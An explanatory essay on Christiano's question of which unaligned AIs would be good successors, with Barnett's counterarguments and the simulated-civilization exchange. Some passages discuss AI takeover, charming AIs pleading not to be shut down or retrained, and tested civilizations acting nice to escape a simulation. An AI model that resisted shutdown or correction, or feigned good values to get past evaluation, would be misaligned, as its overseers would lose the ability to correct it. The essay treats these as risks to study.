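# Paul Christiano's "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" and the arguments from cooperation between civilizations

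## The question and the test for a good successor

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published the essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" in 2018 on his blog and on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI risk. He led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as Gibbs reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026).

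Christiano considers a future in which AI systems that humans built have spread through the universe and achieved their goals. He sees two reasons why such a future could be good. The AIs might be carrying out human wishes, so that their success is also humanity's. Or they might be flourishing on their own terms, and people might have reason to be happy for them anyway. Most of Christiano's work is about getting AIs to carry out human wishes, but this essay is about the second possibility. He asks which of these AIs, if any, people should be content to see inherit the universe.

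### What "unaligned" means here

Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, which he sets out in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The AI is mistaken but still aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An aligned AI can also make moral and psychological errors. It would try to find out what the operator wants, and would weigh whether the choice of fruit is important enough to interrupt the operator. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because a broader one would include many problems that he thinks are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

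An unaligned AI is one that pursues its own aims rather than trying to do what humans want. Those aims could be terrible, pointless, or very good.

This choice of words caused some confusion when the essay came out. One commenter on LessWrong objected that anyone willing to hand the universe to an AI must expect its values to be reasonably close to their own, so the AI is "in fact, aligned" and the question in the title has an obvious answer. The objection holds if "aligned" means something like "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which is roughly how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, had introduced the term. But under Christiano's definition, an unaligned AI could ignore its makers' wishes entirely and still do things with the galaxies that they would be glad of. The commenter is still right that people can judge the AI only by their own values, whichever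 definition they use.

A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, write of AI systems that "merit moral consideration in their own right", and an unaligned AI might well be one. Christiano distinguishes the question of whether an AI is a moral patient from the question of whether it wants good things, which he thinks matters more for the long-run future.

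### The test

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI.

This can be turned into a number with the idea of expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Let the future with an aligned AI be worth 1 and extinction be worth 0. The gamble is then worth

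0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

and a good successor is an AI whose future is worth more than 0.9. A competent aligned AI passes easily, since giving it the keys does not amount to giving up control. For an unaligned AI the bar is high. Christiano does not argue for the figure of 10%, which simply fixes how strict the word "good" is. With a 30% chance of extinction in the gamble, the bar would drop to 0.7.

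The arithmetic is not in the essay, and it assumes, among other things, that extinction is worth nothing. In a later interview with Christiano, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) raised the possibility that intelligent life would evolve again on Earth many millions of years after humans died out. If that gives extinction some value *e*, the bar rises to 0.9 + 0.1*e*, or 0.95 for *e* = 0.5. An AI that expanded through space could also prevent intelligent life from evolving again on Earth and end the prospects of any aliens in its path. A LessWrong commenter concluded that, if valuable alien life is likely out there, an expansionist AI of no moral value would be much worse than humanity blowing itself up with nuclear weapons.

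The future an unaligned AI creates could also have negative value. Another commenter worried that an AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of subordinate minds that suffer while they work for it.

The test also leaves out what happens to people on Earth, which most readers would care about a great deal. Christiano sets this aside and thinks mostly about the other stars and galaxies, and whether people would appreciate what a successor did with them. An AI could therefore score above 0.9 and still be a disaster for everyone alive when it took over. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano had those people in mind when he called an AI takeover "a terrible situation". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that many people would quite likely die, and that even if they did not, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination.

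### How good is the average unaligned AI?

Christiano guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and an unaligned one would otherwise be worth 0, this makes the unaligned future worth 0.25 on average. He was very unsure, and thought that with more reflection the figure could fall to 0% or rise above 90%.

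An average of 0.25 is far below the bar of 0.9, but some individual AIs could still meet it. Suppose, for illustration (the numbers are not Christiano's), that a quarter of the unaligned AIs people might build would produce futures worth 1 and the rest would produce futures worth 0. The average is 0.25, and one AI in four is a good successor. If every unaligned AI would instead produce a future worth exactly 0.25, the average would be the same, but none of them would be a good successor.

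The 25% could also reflect doubt about morality itself. Someone might think there is a one in four chance that nearly all unaligned AIs would use the universe well, and a three in four chance that none would. Some of Christiano's uncertainty is probably of this kind, since it is hard to see how learning about a particular AI design could move the estimate from 0% to 90%.

Christiano's spoken account is closest to the picture in which some AIs are excellent and most are not. Discussing the essay with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2018, he said that an AI half as good as "humans doing their thing" would not excite him much. He was interested in whether anyone could build an unaligned AI that came close to the best achievable outcome. He agreed that most things would not come close, but he thought that some very inhuman AIs would, and he wanted people to understand which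 would and which would not.

### Why the answer might not be zero

Christiano told Wiblin that many people in machine learning and academia are inclined to let a sophisticated AI do its own thing, and to see it as an improvement on humans, as humans are on bacteria. He said that people who work on alignment tend to dismiss this view, and complained that neither group had really engaged with how hard the moral question is. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 follow-up to Christiano's essay, attributes much of the dismissal to a stereotype, the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips.

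Wiblin pressed Christiano on why someone who thinks morality comes down to what they themselves want would care what a differently evolved species wants. Christiano's answer drew on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

The three theories that matter here can lead to different choices in a prisoner's dilemma against a near copy of oneself. If both players cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. *Causal decision theory* is the view that a player should judge a choice only by what it causes. The player's choice doesn't affect the copy, and defecting scores higher whatever the copy does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the player defects. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that the player should also consider what the choice indicates about things it does not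 cause. If the copy makes the same choice 99% of the time, cooperating has an expected value of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, while defecting has one of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04, so the player cooperates. *Updateless decision theory* is the view that the player should follow the policy that looked best before learning their own situation. It differs from the evidential view when, for example, a coin toss decides who moves first and the other player sees that move. An evidential player who has seen the copy cooperate defects for 5 points, because their own choice gives no further evidence about the copy's move. An updateless player compares policies as they looked before the toss. If both players always cooperate, each gets 3. If both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, each averages 2.5. The updateless player therefore cooperates, even after seeing the copy's move.

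Christiano's reply to Wiblin follows the same pattern, with values in place of the coin toss. He argued that before people knew which values they would end up with, they would have benefited in expectation from committing to treat agents with other values kindly. He added that kindness might also make sense if one's decision is correlated with those of agents who want different things. His most developed version of the argument is a thought experiment in which civilizations trade places through simulations, and he thinks it should persuade even a causal decision theorist.

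This reasoning may be less convincing for a real AI. The near copy in the dilemma reasons almost exactly as the player does, but an AI produced by commercial training might have little in common with the people deciding whether to trust it. The weaker the link between its decisions and theirs, the weaker the case for cooperating.

### Why Christiano would still build aligned AI

Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano thinks they should strongly prefer an aligned one. His main reason is option value, the worth of keeping choices open until more is known. He sees no sign that, by the time people build advanced AI, they will have satisfactory answers about what kind of life they want to exist. If they hand the universe to an unaligned AI, they cannot count on getting it back. With an aligned AI, they can keep thinking, and if they eventually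 decide that some other kind of mind should have the universe, their AI can help them build it.

The word "probably" also matters here. If an AI is worth 1 if it is a good successor and 0 otherwise, someone who is 80% sure that it is a good successor would calculate an expected value of 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 of Christiano's gamble.

Option value depends on who holds the options. An AI that is aligned in Christiano's narrow sense serves its operator, and an operator with fixed ideas could use it to impose them on the whole future. Christiano expects people to come to embrace an enormous diversity of good experiences as they grow wiser. That may be right, but solving alignment would not by itself make it happen.

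Christiano also said he was "a bit scared" of the topic, because people could take it as permission to assume without good grounds that things will turn out well. People usually correct mistaken hopes eventually, when events prove them wrong. But he thinks humanity gets to build AI only once, so people might never be able to correct a mistake about it. He doesn't believe that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater moral value.

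Christiano considers an unaligned good successor a "plausible Plan B" if aligned AI turns out to be difficult to build. Finding a good successor is a separate problem from alignment, and might prove much easier or much harder. He told Wiblin that with a really clear answer about which AIs are good, "we could be okay anyway even if we mess up alignment". The difficulty he had in mind in 2018 remains. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he now thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Plan B would still require people to choose their successor deliberately, because an AI that seized power by accident would be whatever the training process happened to produce.

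Christiano ended the essay by naming "which AIs are good successors?" as his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy, because it was neglected and time-sensitive. Very little work had gone into it, even compared with the small amount that had gone into alignment, and he told Wiblin that moral philosophers had engaged with it only a little. A LessWrong commenter suggested that he considered it time-sensitive because most questions in moral philosophy can wait until after people have solved alignment, and this one cannot. The illustration where a quarter of unaligned AIs are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 shows the potential gain from an answer. People who had to pick an AI blindly could expect 0.25, while people who could identify a good one and build it would get 1.

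## An AI that matters morally and an AI that wants good things

Christiano thinks that being a moral patient is different from having preferences that people would regard as good to satisfy. He thinks any link between the two is complex and subtle, and an AI could have either property without the other. In his view, people confuse these properties if they choose a successor by asking whether it is conscious, reasoning that if an AI can be happy and gets what it wants, perhaps they should be happy for it.

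A digital copy of a kind and thoughtful person's brain would probably both matter morally and want good things. A machine that felt real satisfaction each time it made a paperclip would matter morally but wouldn't want anything good. An AI could also want good things without mattering morally, if it felt nothing but still worked to fill the galaxies with happy, interesting lives. An unfeeling program that turned stars into paperclips would neither matter morally nor want good things.

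It would be wrong to torture the conscious paperclip maker, but it would also be a mistake to give it control of the universe. The unfeeling benefactor might easily pass Christiano's test for a good successor, even though people could switch it off without wronging it.

Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter more than its experiences in the long run, presumably because of scale. If an AI controls a billion star systems and needs one of them to run its own mind, its happiness depends on that one system, while its preferences determine what happens in all the others.

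The other systems might contain good lives by accident, if the AI wanted some kind of object that happened to be conscious. Christiano wrote in the comments under his essay that this would probably not produce a morally significant amount of good experience, because nobody would be optimizing for it.

One commenter pointed out that the future might be decided by competition among a huge population of artificial creatures with messy, inconsistent aims, rather than by a single AI with clear preferences. The creatures' experiences might then make up most of the value in the universe, so it would matter a great deal whether they were moral patients.

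### Children and corporations

People who would let a sophisticated AI pursue its own goals usually agree that handing the universe to a paperclip maximizer would be bad, but they don't think a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano believes their intuition comes from comparing AIs to children. They imagine their artificial children spreading through space and making some strange equivalent of art.

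Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate as comparing them to children, though he doesn't think either comparison is close to accurate. An automated PepsiCo could also spread through the universe, doing some strange equivalent of maximizing profit. He accepts that this might turn out to be valuable in itself, or that people might never build an AI like that, but he finds neither obvious. He uses the corporation to show how much the comparison with children assumes.

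Both comparisons break down quickly. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, which was written partly with GPT-4 as a commentary on the essay, points out that children share their parents' biology and usually develop empathy, while corporations have no experiences of their own and operate under laws that a state can enforce. An unaligned AI might lack empathy and also be free of legal constraints.

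In his 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano also described a more careful version of the optimistic view. On this version, a paperclip maximizer is possible, but engineers would have to go out of their way to make one. Evolution produced humans, so perhaps a similar process of trial and error would produce something else worth having. Someone who held this view might add that people today would resent it if their ancestors had tried to fix the values of the whole future. Wiblin wasn't persuaded by the comparison with ancestors, because people today are built very much like people 500 years ago, and an AI might be built completely differently. Christiano didn't put much weight on it either.

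One LessWrong commenter expected human descendants a million years from now to have values almost as alien as a paperclip maximizer's, and so valued the maximizer's flourishing only a little less than theirs. Christiano replied that this view is rare, and that the importance of avoiding a future of paperclips depends on how much worse it is than a flourishing one. If its value is halfway between that of extinction and that of a flourishing future, avoiding it is still nearly as important as avoiding extinction.

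### Misplaced sympathy

Christiano's distinction matters in practice because developers can train an AI to seem sympathetic whether or not it deserves sympathy. He imagines a world full of charming, persuasive AIs that want "random garbage" and plead with people not to shut them down or impose human values on them. Anyone who doubted them would look like a moral monster.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano said he didn't expect society to treat AIs as machines under the law and take their property away. People sometimes cite that possibility to dismiss the idea that AIs could own resources and pursue their own ends. He thought AIs would have a strong interest in keeping what they controlled, would have a plausible moral claim to it, and would be more articulate than human lobbyists. He didn't hold these opinions firmly, and described them as "40% views" rather than 80% ones.

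Wiblin suggested that people could care about AIs without giving them power. He wants pigs to have good lives, but he wouldn't give them a share of the economy to run as they liked. Christiano agreed with the reasoning but thought it was unusual. He said most people closely connect moral concern for a being with the belief that it deserves liberty and self-determination. Christiano cares about the welfare of AIs and expects some to be moral patients eventually, but he thinks it could still be a terrible moral error to create them or give them more authority over the world.

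The opposite error is to treat AI cruelly. Christiano grants that humans are quite capable of terribly mistreating creatures that deserve better. He proposes thinking carefully about what kind of AI people are building, and acting with compassion while they are unsure whether it can suffer.

Bradley and Saad argue that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely challenging to avoid both mistreating them and releasing dangerous ones, because the two problems interact. For example, developers may want to confine an AI, deceive it in tests and rewrite its aims, all of which would be wrong to do to an innocent person. An AI's moral status gives people a reason to treat it well but doesn't make it a better ruler, since even an AI that people treat well may want something worthless.

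Christiano's concern for AIs gives him another reason to support alignment. If people care about what AIs want, they should try to create AIs whose wants are compatible with everyone else's. Otherwise they will create a large new group of beings whose interests conflict with their own.

### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers its value under several moral views, including total utilitarianism, which holds that the best world is the one with the most total welfare, no matter whose it is. On this view, the conscious paperclip maker's satisfaction counts. Barnett compares its goal to a person's desire for a luxury watch, which is hardly nobler, though getting the watch can still make the person happy.

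Barnett doesn't think consciousness will be rare. Octopuses and humans are both widely believed to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion, about 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may also arise in sophisticated AIs. He also doubts that their aims will be random. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so AIs will probably absorb human ideas about what is valuable, even if their preferences aren't exactly human.

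Barnett also thinks humans set a low standard. Few people are total utilitarians. People mostly create other conscious creatures for some further purpose, such as food. Many would prefer to leave a wilderness as it is, even if a data centre on the same land could run an immense number of happy minds. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and may be close to neutral. In the comments on his post, he put the chance that alignment work is harmful by total utilitarian standards at more than 30%. He still supports it because it would clearly benefit people alive today.

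Christiano would not start from the same place, since he finds total utilitarianism unappealing and gives it little weight. But his point about by-products also applies if one accepts Barnett's starting point, and one of Barnett's critics developed it further. The critic expected nearly all the value in the future to come from people or AIs who were deliberately trying to create it. Suppose, to take some invented numbers, that computing power used to create good lives produces 1,000 times as much value as computing power used for anything else. If humans use 10% of theirs in this way, the average value of a unit is

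0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9

If AIs use none of their resources in this way, the average is 1. So it hardly matters that most humans are not utilitarians, as long as some want to do good on a large scale and can get the resources. The critic thought they could, because most people might compete for status by buying land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving computing power cheap for the minority who wanted it.

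Barnett answered that happiness is worth as much when the motive is selfish. An AI that used its resources to give itself intensely good experiences would add as much to total happiness as an altruist who gave them to someone else. The critic thought that current training methods were more likely to produce AIs that care about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences. Barnett's case is fairly strong if AIs mainly want to feel good, but weaker if they mainly want paperclips, because any pleasure they took in the paperclips would be a by-product and there might not be much of it.

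Another commenter objected with a simple model that has a million possible sets of values, all using human moral concepts. Humans hold 1,000 of them, including the commenter's own. An aligned AI that weighs all human values equally gives the commenter's values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI picks its values at random from the million, so on average it gives them a weight of 1 in 1,000,000. In this model, even someone who shares few people's values would do much better with humans in charge.

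Barnett replied that values also change when one human generation replaces another. Utilitarianism was not really part of human culture 500 years ago, and nobody can be sure that future humans will keep it. The commenter agreed that this was a concern, but expected to have much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI. Humans feel pleasure, pain and empathy, which helps explain why some become utilitarians. AIs may lack all three. Pain seems to help humans learn, but gradient descent, the standard method of training an AI, adjusts the system from outside, and the AI never receives its score as something it could feel.

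Barnett and the commenter had different AIs in mind. Barnett was thinking of AIs that companies had trained to be agreeable and humanlike, and that were unaligned only in the way that an employee who doesn't share all of the company's goals is. The commenter had been imagining something much stranger, and was willing to be more optimistic about an AI that had been through that much alignment work. Barnett's argument is quite plausible for an AI like the employee, but much weaker for one whose training has failed badly.

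### A human ruler or an AI ruler

The comparison also changes if the alternative to an AI ruler is a human dictator. In 2025 Tom Davidson argued that an AI that took over the world might have better values than a human who did. This argument has some merit, because companies try to train their AIs to be honest and considerate, while a person who would seize the world is likely to be unusually ruthless.

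But a takeover is evidence that the AI has bad values. Suppose that 90% of advanced AIs have good values, and that 1% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones would seize power if they could. Out of 1,000 AIs, 9 good ones and 50 bad ones would seize power. If we knew only that an AI had taken over, we should therefore think it about 15% likely to have good values, down from 90%. The numbers are illustrative, but the effect will be large whenever good AIs are much less likely than bad ones to seize power.

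The same reasoning counts against a human who takes over. It may count more heavily against an AI, because its developers will usually have trained it not to seize power, so a takeover is evidence that the training failed. A human can become a dictator without anything having gone wrong in their upbringing. The objection doesn't apply to an AI that people have examined and chosen to put in charge, as in Christiano's Plan B.

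### Reaching good values by another route

A good successor might have to share human values even if it need not be aligned in Christiano's narrow sense. One commenter argued that these values are complex and fragile, so a randomly generated AI would almost certainly not share them. On this view, a good successor would have to come from a process that roughly copied human values, such as a rerun of evolution or an attempt at alignment that nearly worked.

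This may well be right about how people could get a good successor, but it doesn't settle how close the match must be. People can be glad that someone else enjoys things they wouldn't enjoy themselves, and they can value someone's love for a person they don't love. They probably wouldn't feel the same about a being whose only motive was hatred. Another commenter suggested that people ask whether they could imagine wanting what the AI wants if only inessential facts about them were different. That test seems reasonable, but it doesn't specify which facts are essential, and the commenter didn't claim to know.

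The objection also depends on human values being the standard. A moral realist, who believes that moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, would want a successor to discover those facts and might not care whether it resembled humans. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that humans might be better than average at discovering them, since many other agents might have no concept of morality. But he added that if humans have done fairly well, it would be a strange coincidence if success were extremely unlikely, so another intelligent species might have a decent chance too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because only beings with some grasp of morality would ask the question, and they would find that they had done fairly well however rare such success was.

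### Suffering as a by-product

If good experiences could arise as a by-product of an AI's work, so could bad ones. The LessWrong commenter who worried about suffering among an AI's subordinate minds, and who had co-written a paper on the subject, explained how it might arise. Pain is widespread among animals, probably because it helps guide behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that needed huge numbers of workers might therefore build them to feel pain if that made them more effective. Humans evolved empathy while living among other humans, but an AI with no rivals or partners might have no reason to develop it. If even simple minds can suffer, an indifferent AI is likely to create more minds that do.

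In the discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter doubted that pain would be very useful to an AI that could foresee the consequences of its actions. People who work hard towards a goal mostly try to avoid pain and rarely use it as motivation. But the commenter thought fear and stress might be useful even to very intelligent minds, and could be common in a civilization of AIs.

An aligned AI could also cause this kind of suffering. If its operators cared only about humans, it might have no reason to care about the minds that worked for them. Humanity's treatment of farm animals suggests that people might accept this. But if people remained in control, they could still decide later to treat those minds better.

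Even a small chance of such an outcome could disqualify a successor. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of creating a future as good as an aligned one, worth 1, and a 1% chance of creating a future full of suffering, worth −10. Its expected value is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, just below the 0.9 that Christiano's test requires.

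## The exchange of worlds between simulated civilizations

An AI could pass Christiano's test because people would like what it did with the universe. Christiano also thinks some AIs would pass because of how people ought to treat strangers, an argument he bases on the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who can offer him little in return, largely because he would want their help if the situations were reversed. In *The golden rule*, Christiano (2014) had already applied the rule more widely than most people do, extending it to people who don't exist yet and treating their interest in coming into existence as he would treat his own.

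Christiano would be hesitant about the people of Earth harming the people of Alpha Centauri for their own benefit, for many of the same reasons that he would object to one country doing it to another. If alignment is difficult, humans may stand in a similar relationship to an unaligned AI. Humans have all the power, in a sense, because they got here first. But if they use it to keep every unaligned AI from existing, they may go extinct or end up with an AI that nobody is happy with. Christiano suggests that a "good cosmic citizen" might rather hand over control to an utterly alien AI than take that risk.

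The argument is more convincing the more similar the two sides are. Suppose a single process produces all civilizations, and a random draw determines which get a planet and which exist only if somebody else makes room for them. Before the draw, every civilization would want the lucky ones to be generous. Christiano would find the argument extremely compelling if an AI came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilizations as humanity, but he accepts that in reality there are almost certainly differences. For example, there may be no world in which an AI that a company trained on human text has to decide whether to make room for anything like humans.

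One commenter preferred a version of the rule under which people should treat others as those others want to be treated. Taken literally, this would require people to give the universe to a paperclip maximizer.

### How the exchange works

Christiano's thought experiment restores the symmetry by replacing the trained AI with an evolved civilization. People simulate Earth and wait, or restart the simulation, until evolution produces intelligent creatures and a civilization. When that civilization is slightly less mature than humanity, they show it the real world and give it control of that world.

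It seems odd to give the world to a civilization that is less mature than ours and will soon have to build AI itself. Christiano explained in the comments that the aliens would be running on computers, perhaps at a thousand times human speed, and could quickly overtake humanity. An ecological disaster would not threaten them in the same way. They would also think nearly as fast as any AI they built, which should make their alignment problem easier. He compared them to humans who had learned to upload their brains. Another commenter asked why people wouldn't just upload themselves instead. They probably should if they can, but they would learn nothing from it about whether to trust an alien mind.

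Suppose that every civilization follows this strategy. Each gives its world to simulated aliens, and aliens elsewhere give a world to simulated creatures like its own people. Christiano calls this "a kind of interstellar shuffle". If the new owners use each world about as well as the old ones would have, every civilization can expect something close to 1, compared with 0.9 from the gamble. Some people might prefer to stay in their own universe, and might see the shuffle itself as a moral catastrophe. Christiano is sceptical of this objection, but it will matter a lot to anyone who cares more about particular people than about civilizations like theirs.

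### Testing the aliens

The obvious problem is that some civilizations will accept a world and refuse to give one. The nice civilizations then lose their planets, while the mean ones keep theirs and get another. Christiano notes that some moral views would allow this transfer, but many would not.

Christiano's solution is to test the aliens before letting them out of the simulation. Since people are running it, they can check whether the aliens would themselves hand control to a simulated civilization rather than risk extinction. People would hand over the world only to aliens that would do the same. The nice civilizations then trade places with one another, while the mean ones face the risk of extinction without help.

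"Nice" has a narrow meaning here. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 commentary on the essay, objects that the argument relies heavily on the word, which is hard to define even among humans. The narrow meaning is enough to reward generosity, but it doesn't guarantee that the aliens will do anything worthwhile, since a civilization could pass the test out of shrewdness and then fill the galaxy with miserable workers.

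Testing also takes a lot of computation. If only 10% of civilizations would accept the trade, people have to evolve about ten to find one that passes, which takes ten times as much computation as evolving one. Each simulation might need nearly as much computing power as all of humanity's computers. Christiano thinks methods that use less computation would be enough. People could stop the simulation a little before the aliens start building AI, then predict what they would decide by simulating many individuals or small groups making the most relevant choices. He imagines that someone could predict the modern human world this way without ever simulating a population of more than 100,000.

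However, deciding when to stop the simulation is hard. One commenter pointed out that the aliens may build their own AI inside it if it runs too long, and may not have made any useful decisions if it ends too early.

The 2023 commentary also raises a moral concern about the simulations. Simulated creatures with human-level intelligence would probably be able to feel something like pain, and if they ran simulations of their own, the suffering could multiply. Rerunning evolution would presumably involve vast numbers of simulated animals too. If nine out of ten civilizations fail the test, people will have to decide whether to shut down the ones that failed or pay to keep them running.

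### Does it matter how people make the aliens?

In practice, people would want to take shortcuts, such as making the simulated planets 10% smaller, choosing some of the random events so that life appears sooner, or running a smaller population for more generations. Christiano has a weak intuition that none of this would greatly change the moral value of the resulting civilization.

Whether the aliens evolved naturally could affect the test, because people need to know what the aliens would do under realistic conditions. Christiano answers that the aliens don't have to evolve naturally as long as they believe they did. People could evolve them by any convenient method and then put them in a world with a plausible sky and fossil record. He thinks the decision-theoretic case for the exchange is more sensitive to such details than the golden rule is, but that it still holds if the fake history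 is good enough to fool the aliens. In support, he asks how people know that their own history and sky aren't fake.

### Why hand over a world?

An updateless reasoner has reason to take part because, before knowing whether they will have the planet or be in the simulation, they would choose the policy of giving worlds to civilizations that would do the same. They stick to this policy even after learning that they have the planet.

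Christiano thinks a causal decision theorist, who looks only at what a choice causes, should find a similar argument persuasive. Humans have little reason to think they are outside a simulation, deciding whether to create aliens, rather than inside one, where somebody is testing them for kindness. If they are inside, trying to hand over their world gets them out.

The following illustration (the numbers are not Christiano's) shows how likely a test would have to be. Let *q* be the probability that people are inside a test and *a* be the value to them of what the aliens would do with their world. As before, a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Assume that the test is perfect and that a civilization that fails it gets nothing.

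| | Outside, with a real world to give | Inside a test |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | *a* | 1 |
| Take the gamble | 0.9 | 0 |

Handing over is then worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*, and the gamble is worth 0.9(1 − *q*). Handing over is better if

*q* > (0.9 − *a*) / (1.9 − *a*)

If people see no value in what the aliens would do (*a* = 0), they need to be at least 47% sure they are in a test. If they think the aliens would do half as well as an aligned AI (*a* = 0.5), 29% is enough.

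A simple estimate puts *q* at 50%, just above the required 47%. Suppose a fraction *p* of civilizations accept the exchange, and each of those tests 1/*p* simulated civilizations to find one that passes. There will be *p* × 1/*p* = 1 simulated civilization for every outside one, whatever *p* is, so *q* is 50%. This may be why Christiano says that, apart from the extra resources needed, his calculation doesn't depend much on how many civilizations accept. But the resources used for the simulations could easily outweigh the small margin above 47%. If tests were ten times rarer, because evolving a civilization is so hard, *q* would be about 9%, and handing over would be worthwhile only if *a* were above 0.8.

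The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument is of limited help in estimating *q*. In the abstract of his 2003 paper, which Mind Matters (2022) quotes, Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: humans will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations almost never run many simulations of their evolutionary history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Even if the third is true, most simulations might be for research or entertainment. Only tests count towards *q*, because handing over a world would bring no reward in other simulations.

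Christiano warns that the argument depends on how accurately the simulators can judge intentions, and on whether a civilization can look nice and then defect. Suppose that civilizations that would hand over pass the test 90% of the time, and that those that wouldn't pass 30% of the time. Handing over now improves the chance of release by only 60 percentage points, and the threshold becomes

*q* > (0.9 − *a*) / (0.6 + 0.9 − *a*)

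This is 60% for *a* = 0 and 40% for *a* = 0.5. If both kinds of civilization pass equally often, there is no selfish reason to hand over the world. A poor test also lets in more impostors, who may do worse things with the world, so *a* is likely to fall.

The argument also has difficulty persuading a causal reasoner. If the simulators decide based on what they saw earlier, the reasoner's choice can no longer affect their decision, so the reasoner should take the gamble. The argument works better if the choice is part of the evidence, for example if the reasoner is in one of the small simulations that Christiano proposes as a test that takes little computation.

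Christiano finds the decision theory "really weird and complicated" and is very unsure of the right answer. When he returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2019, Wiblin and Harris moved a segment on decision theory and acausal cooperation to an outtake, which Wiblin described as "more or less a trainwreck".

### Two ways to be a good successor

A commenter proposed dividing good successors into two kinds. A *directly* good successor uses this part of the universe in ways people value. Handing over to an *indirectly* good successor "causes" an aligned AI to get control of some remote part of the universe. (The quotation marks are the commenter's, since the link need not be causal.) In the illustration, *a* is the direct value, and the 1 in the table is the indirect reward. Aliens with *a* = 0 could still be good successors if *q* were high enough.

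Christiano agreed that the division made sense and was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind. But he thought the line was blurred. People who imagine not knowing which values they will have may end up treating aliens well, and it isn't clear whether they are following their own values or making a deal with agents who have different ones.

The same commenter worried about counting one intuition twice. Someone might care about aliens for their own sake because of the golden rule, and then apply updateless reasoning, which also recommends being nice to aliens. They could end up too nice, or too sure that they should be. Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition that comes before any separation between values and decision theory. If he learned that decision theory fully captured it, he would treat it as weaker evidence about his values, though he might endorse some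 double counting. If someone set *a* at 0.5, but 0.3 of that came from a feeling that generosity tends to be returned, correcting for the double counting would lower *a* to 0.2 and raise the threshold for *q* from 29% to 41%.

### Can anyone run the test?

Several commenters doubted that the test was feasible. One noted that a civilization willing to give its world to anyone would pass a simple test of generosity, but handing control to it would amount to handing control to a random civilization. People therefore need to find aliens that apply the same test to the aliens they simulate, who must in turn look for aliens that do the same.

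Christiano thought a simple rule was enough. People should let the aliens out with a probability equal to the chance that the aliens would run the same scheme. If the aliens came up with a cleverer scheme, people could judge it when they saw it. The commenter objected that the definition is circular, because "the same scheme" refers to itself. Christiano conceded that he couldn't define it formally, but he thought that people watching someone build an AI could tell whether that person was following the scheme.

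The commenter also pointed out that a perfect simulation of a civilization uses less computing power than its creators have. If the aliens have to run a perfect simulation too, the civilization they simulate must be smaller still, so control can only pass to smaller civilizations. To avoid this, people have to predict what the aliens would do after an experiment that the aliens never run. Christiano suggested faking the result. Simulating a human who believes they have seen the output of an enormous computation takes about as much computation as simulating a human brain, far less than the enormous computation itself.

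The commenter still doubted that humans understand much about how alien societies would develop. Predicting their behaviour might be about as hard as alignment, and anyone who could do it might be able to use the same skill to align an AI made from simulated evolution. Christiano replied that people who could rerun evolution could run a great many simulations. They could see what many different groups would do under various conditions, and could even recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes important decisions. He thought creating an alien civilization in the first place would be the incredibly difficult part.

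His reply is reasonable for aliens who don't suspect they are in a simulation. It is less reassuring if they work it out, since they would then have every reason to act nice until they got out. Recruiting some of them as advisers would reveal the simulation to at least those aliens.

### A network of civilizations

One of the sceptical commenters also suggested a more general model of the exchange. Each civilization is a point in a network, with arrows to the civilizations it might hand control to and to final outcomes, such as extinction or an aligned AI, where the process stops. Each arrow has a probability. This is a Markov chain, and PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, works in a similar way. People should choose whom to hand control to so that a good final outcome is as likely as possible.

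For example, suppose that every civilization has a 50% chance of reaching a good outcome by itself, a 40% chance of handing over to another civilization of the same kind, and a 10% chance of going extinct. If *V* is the total chance of a good outcome, then *V* = 0.5 + 0.4*V*, which gives

*V* = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83

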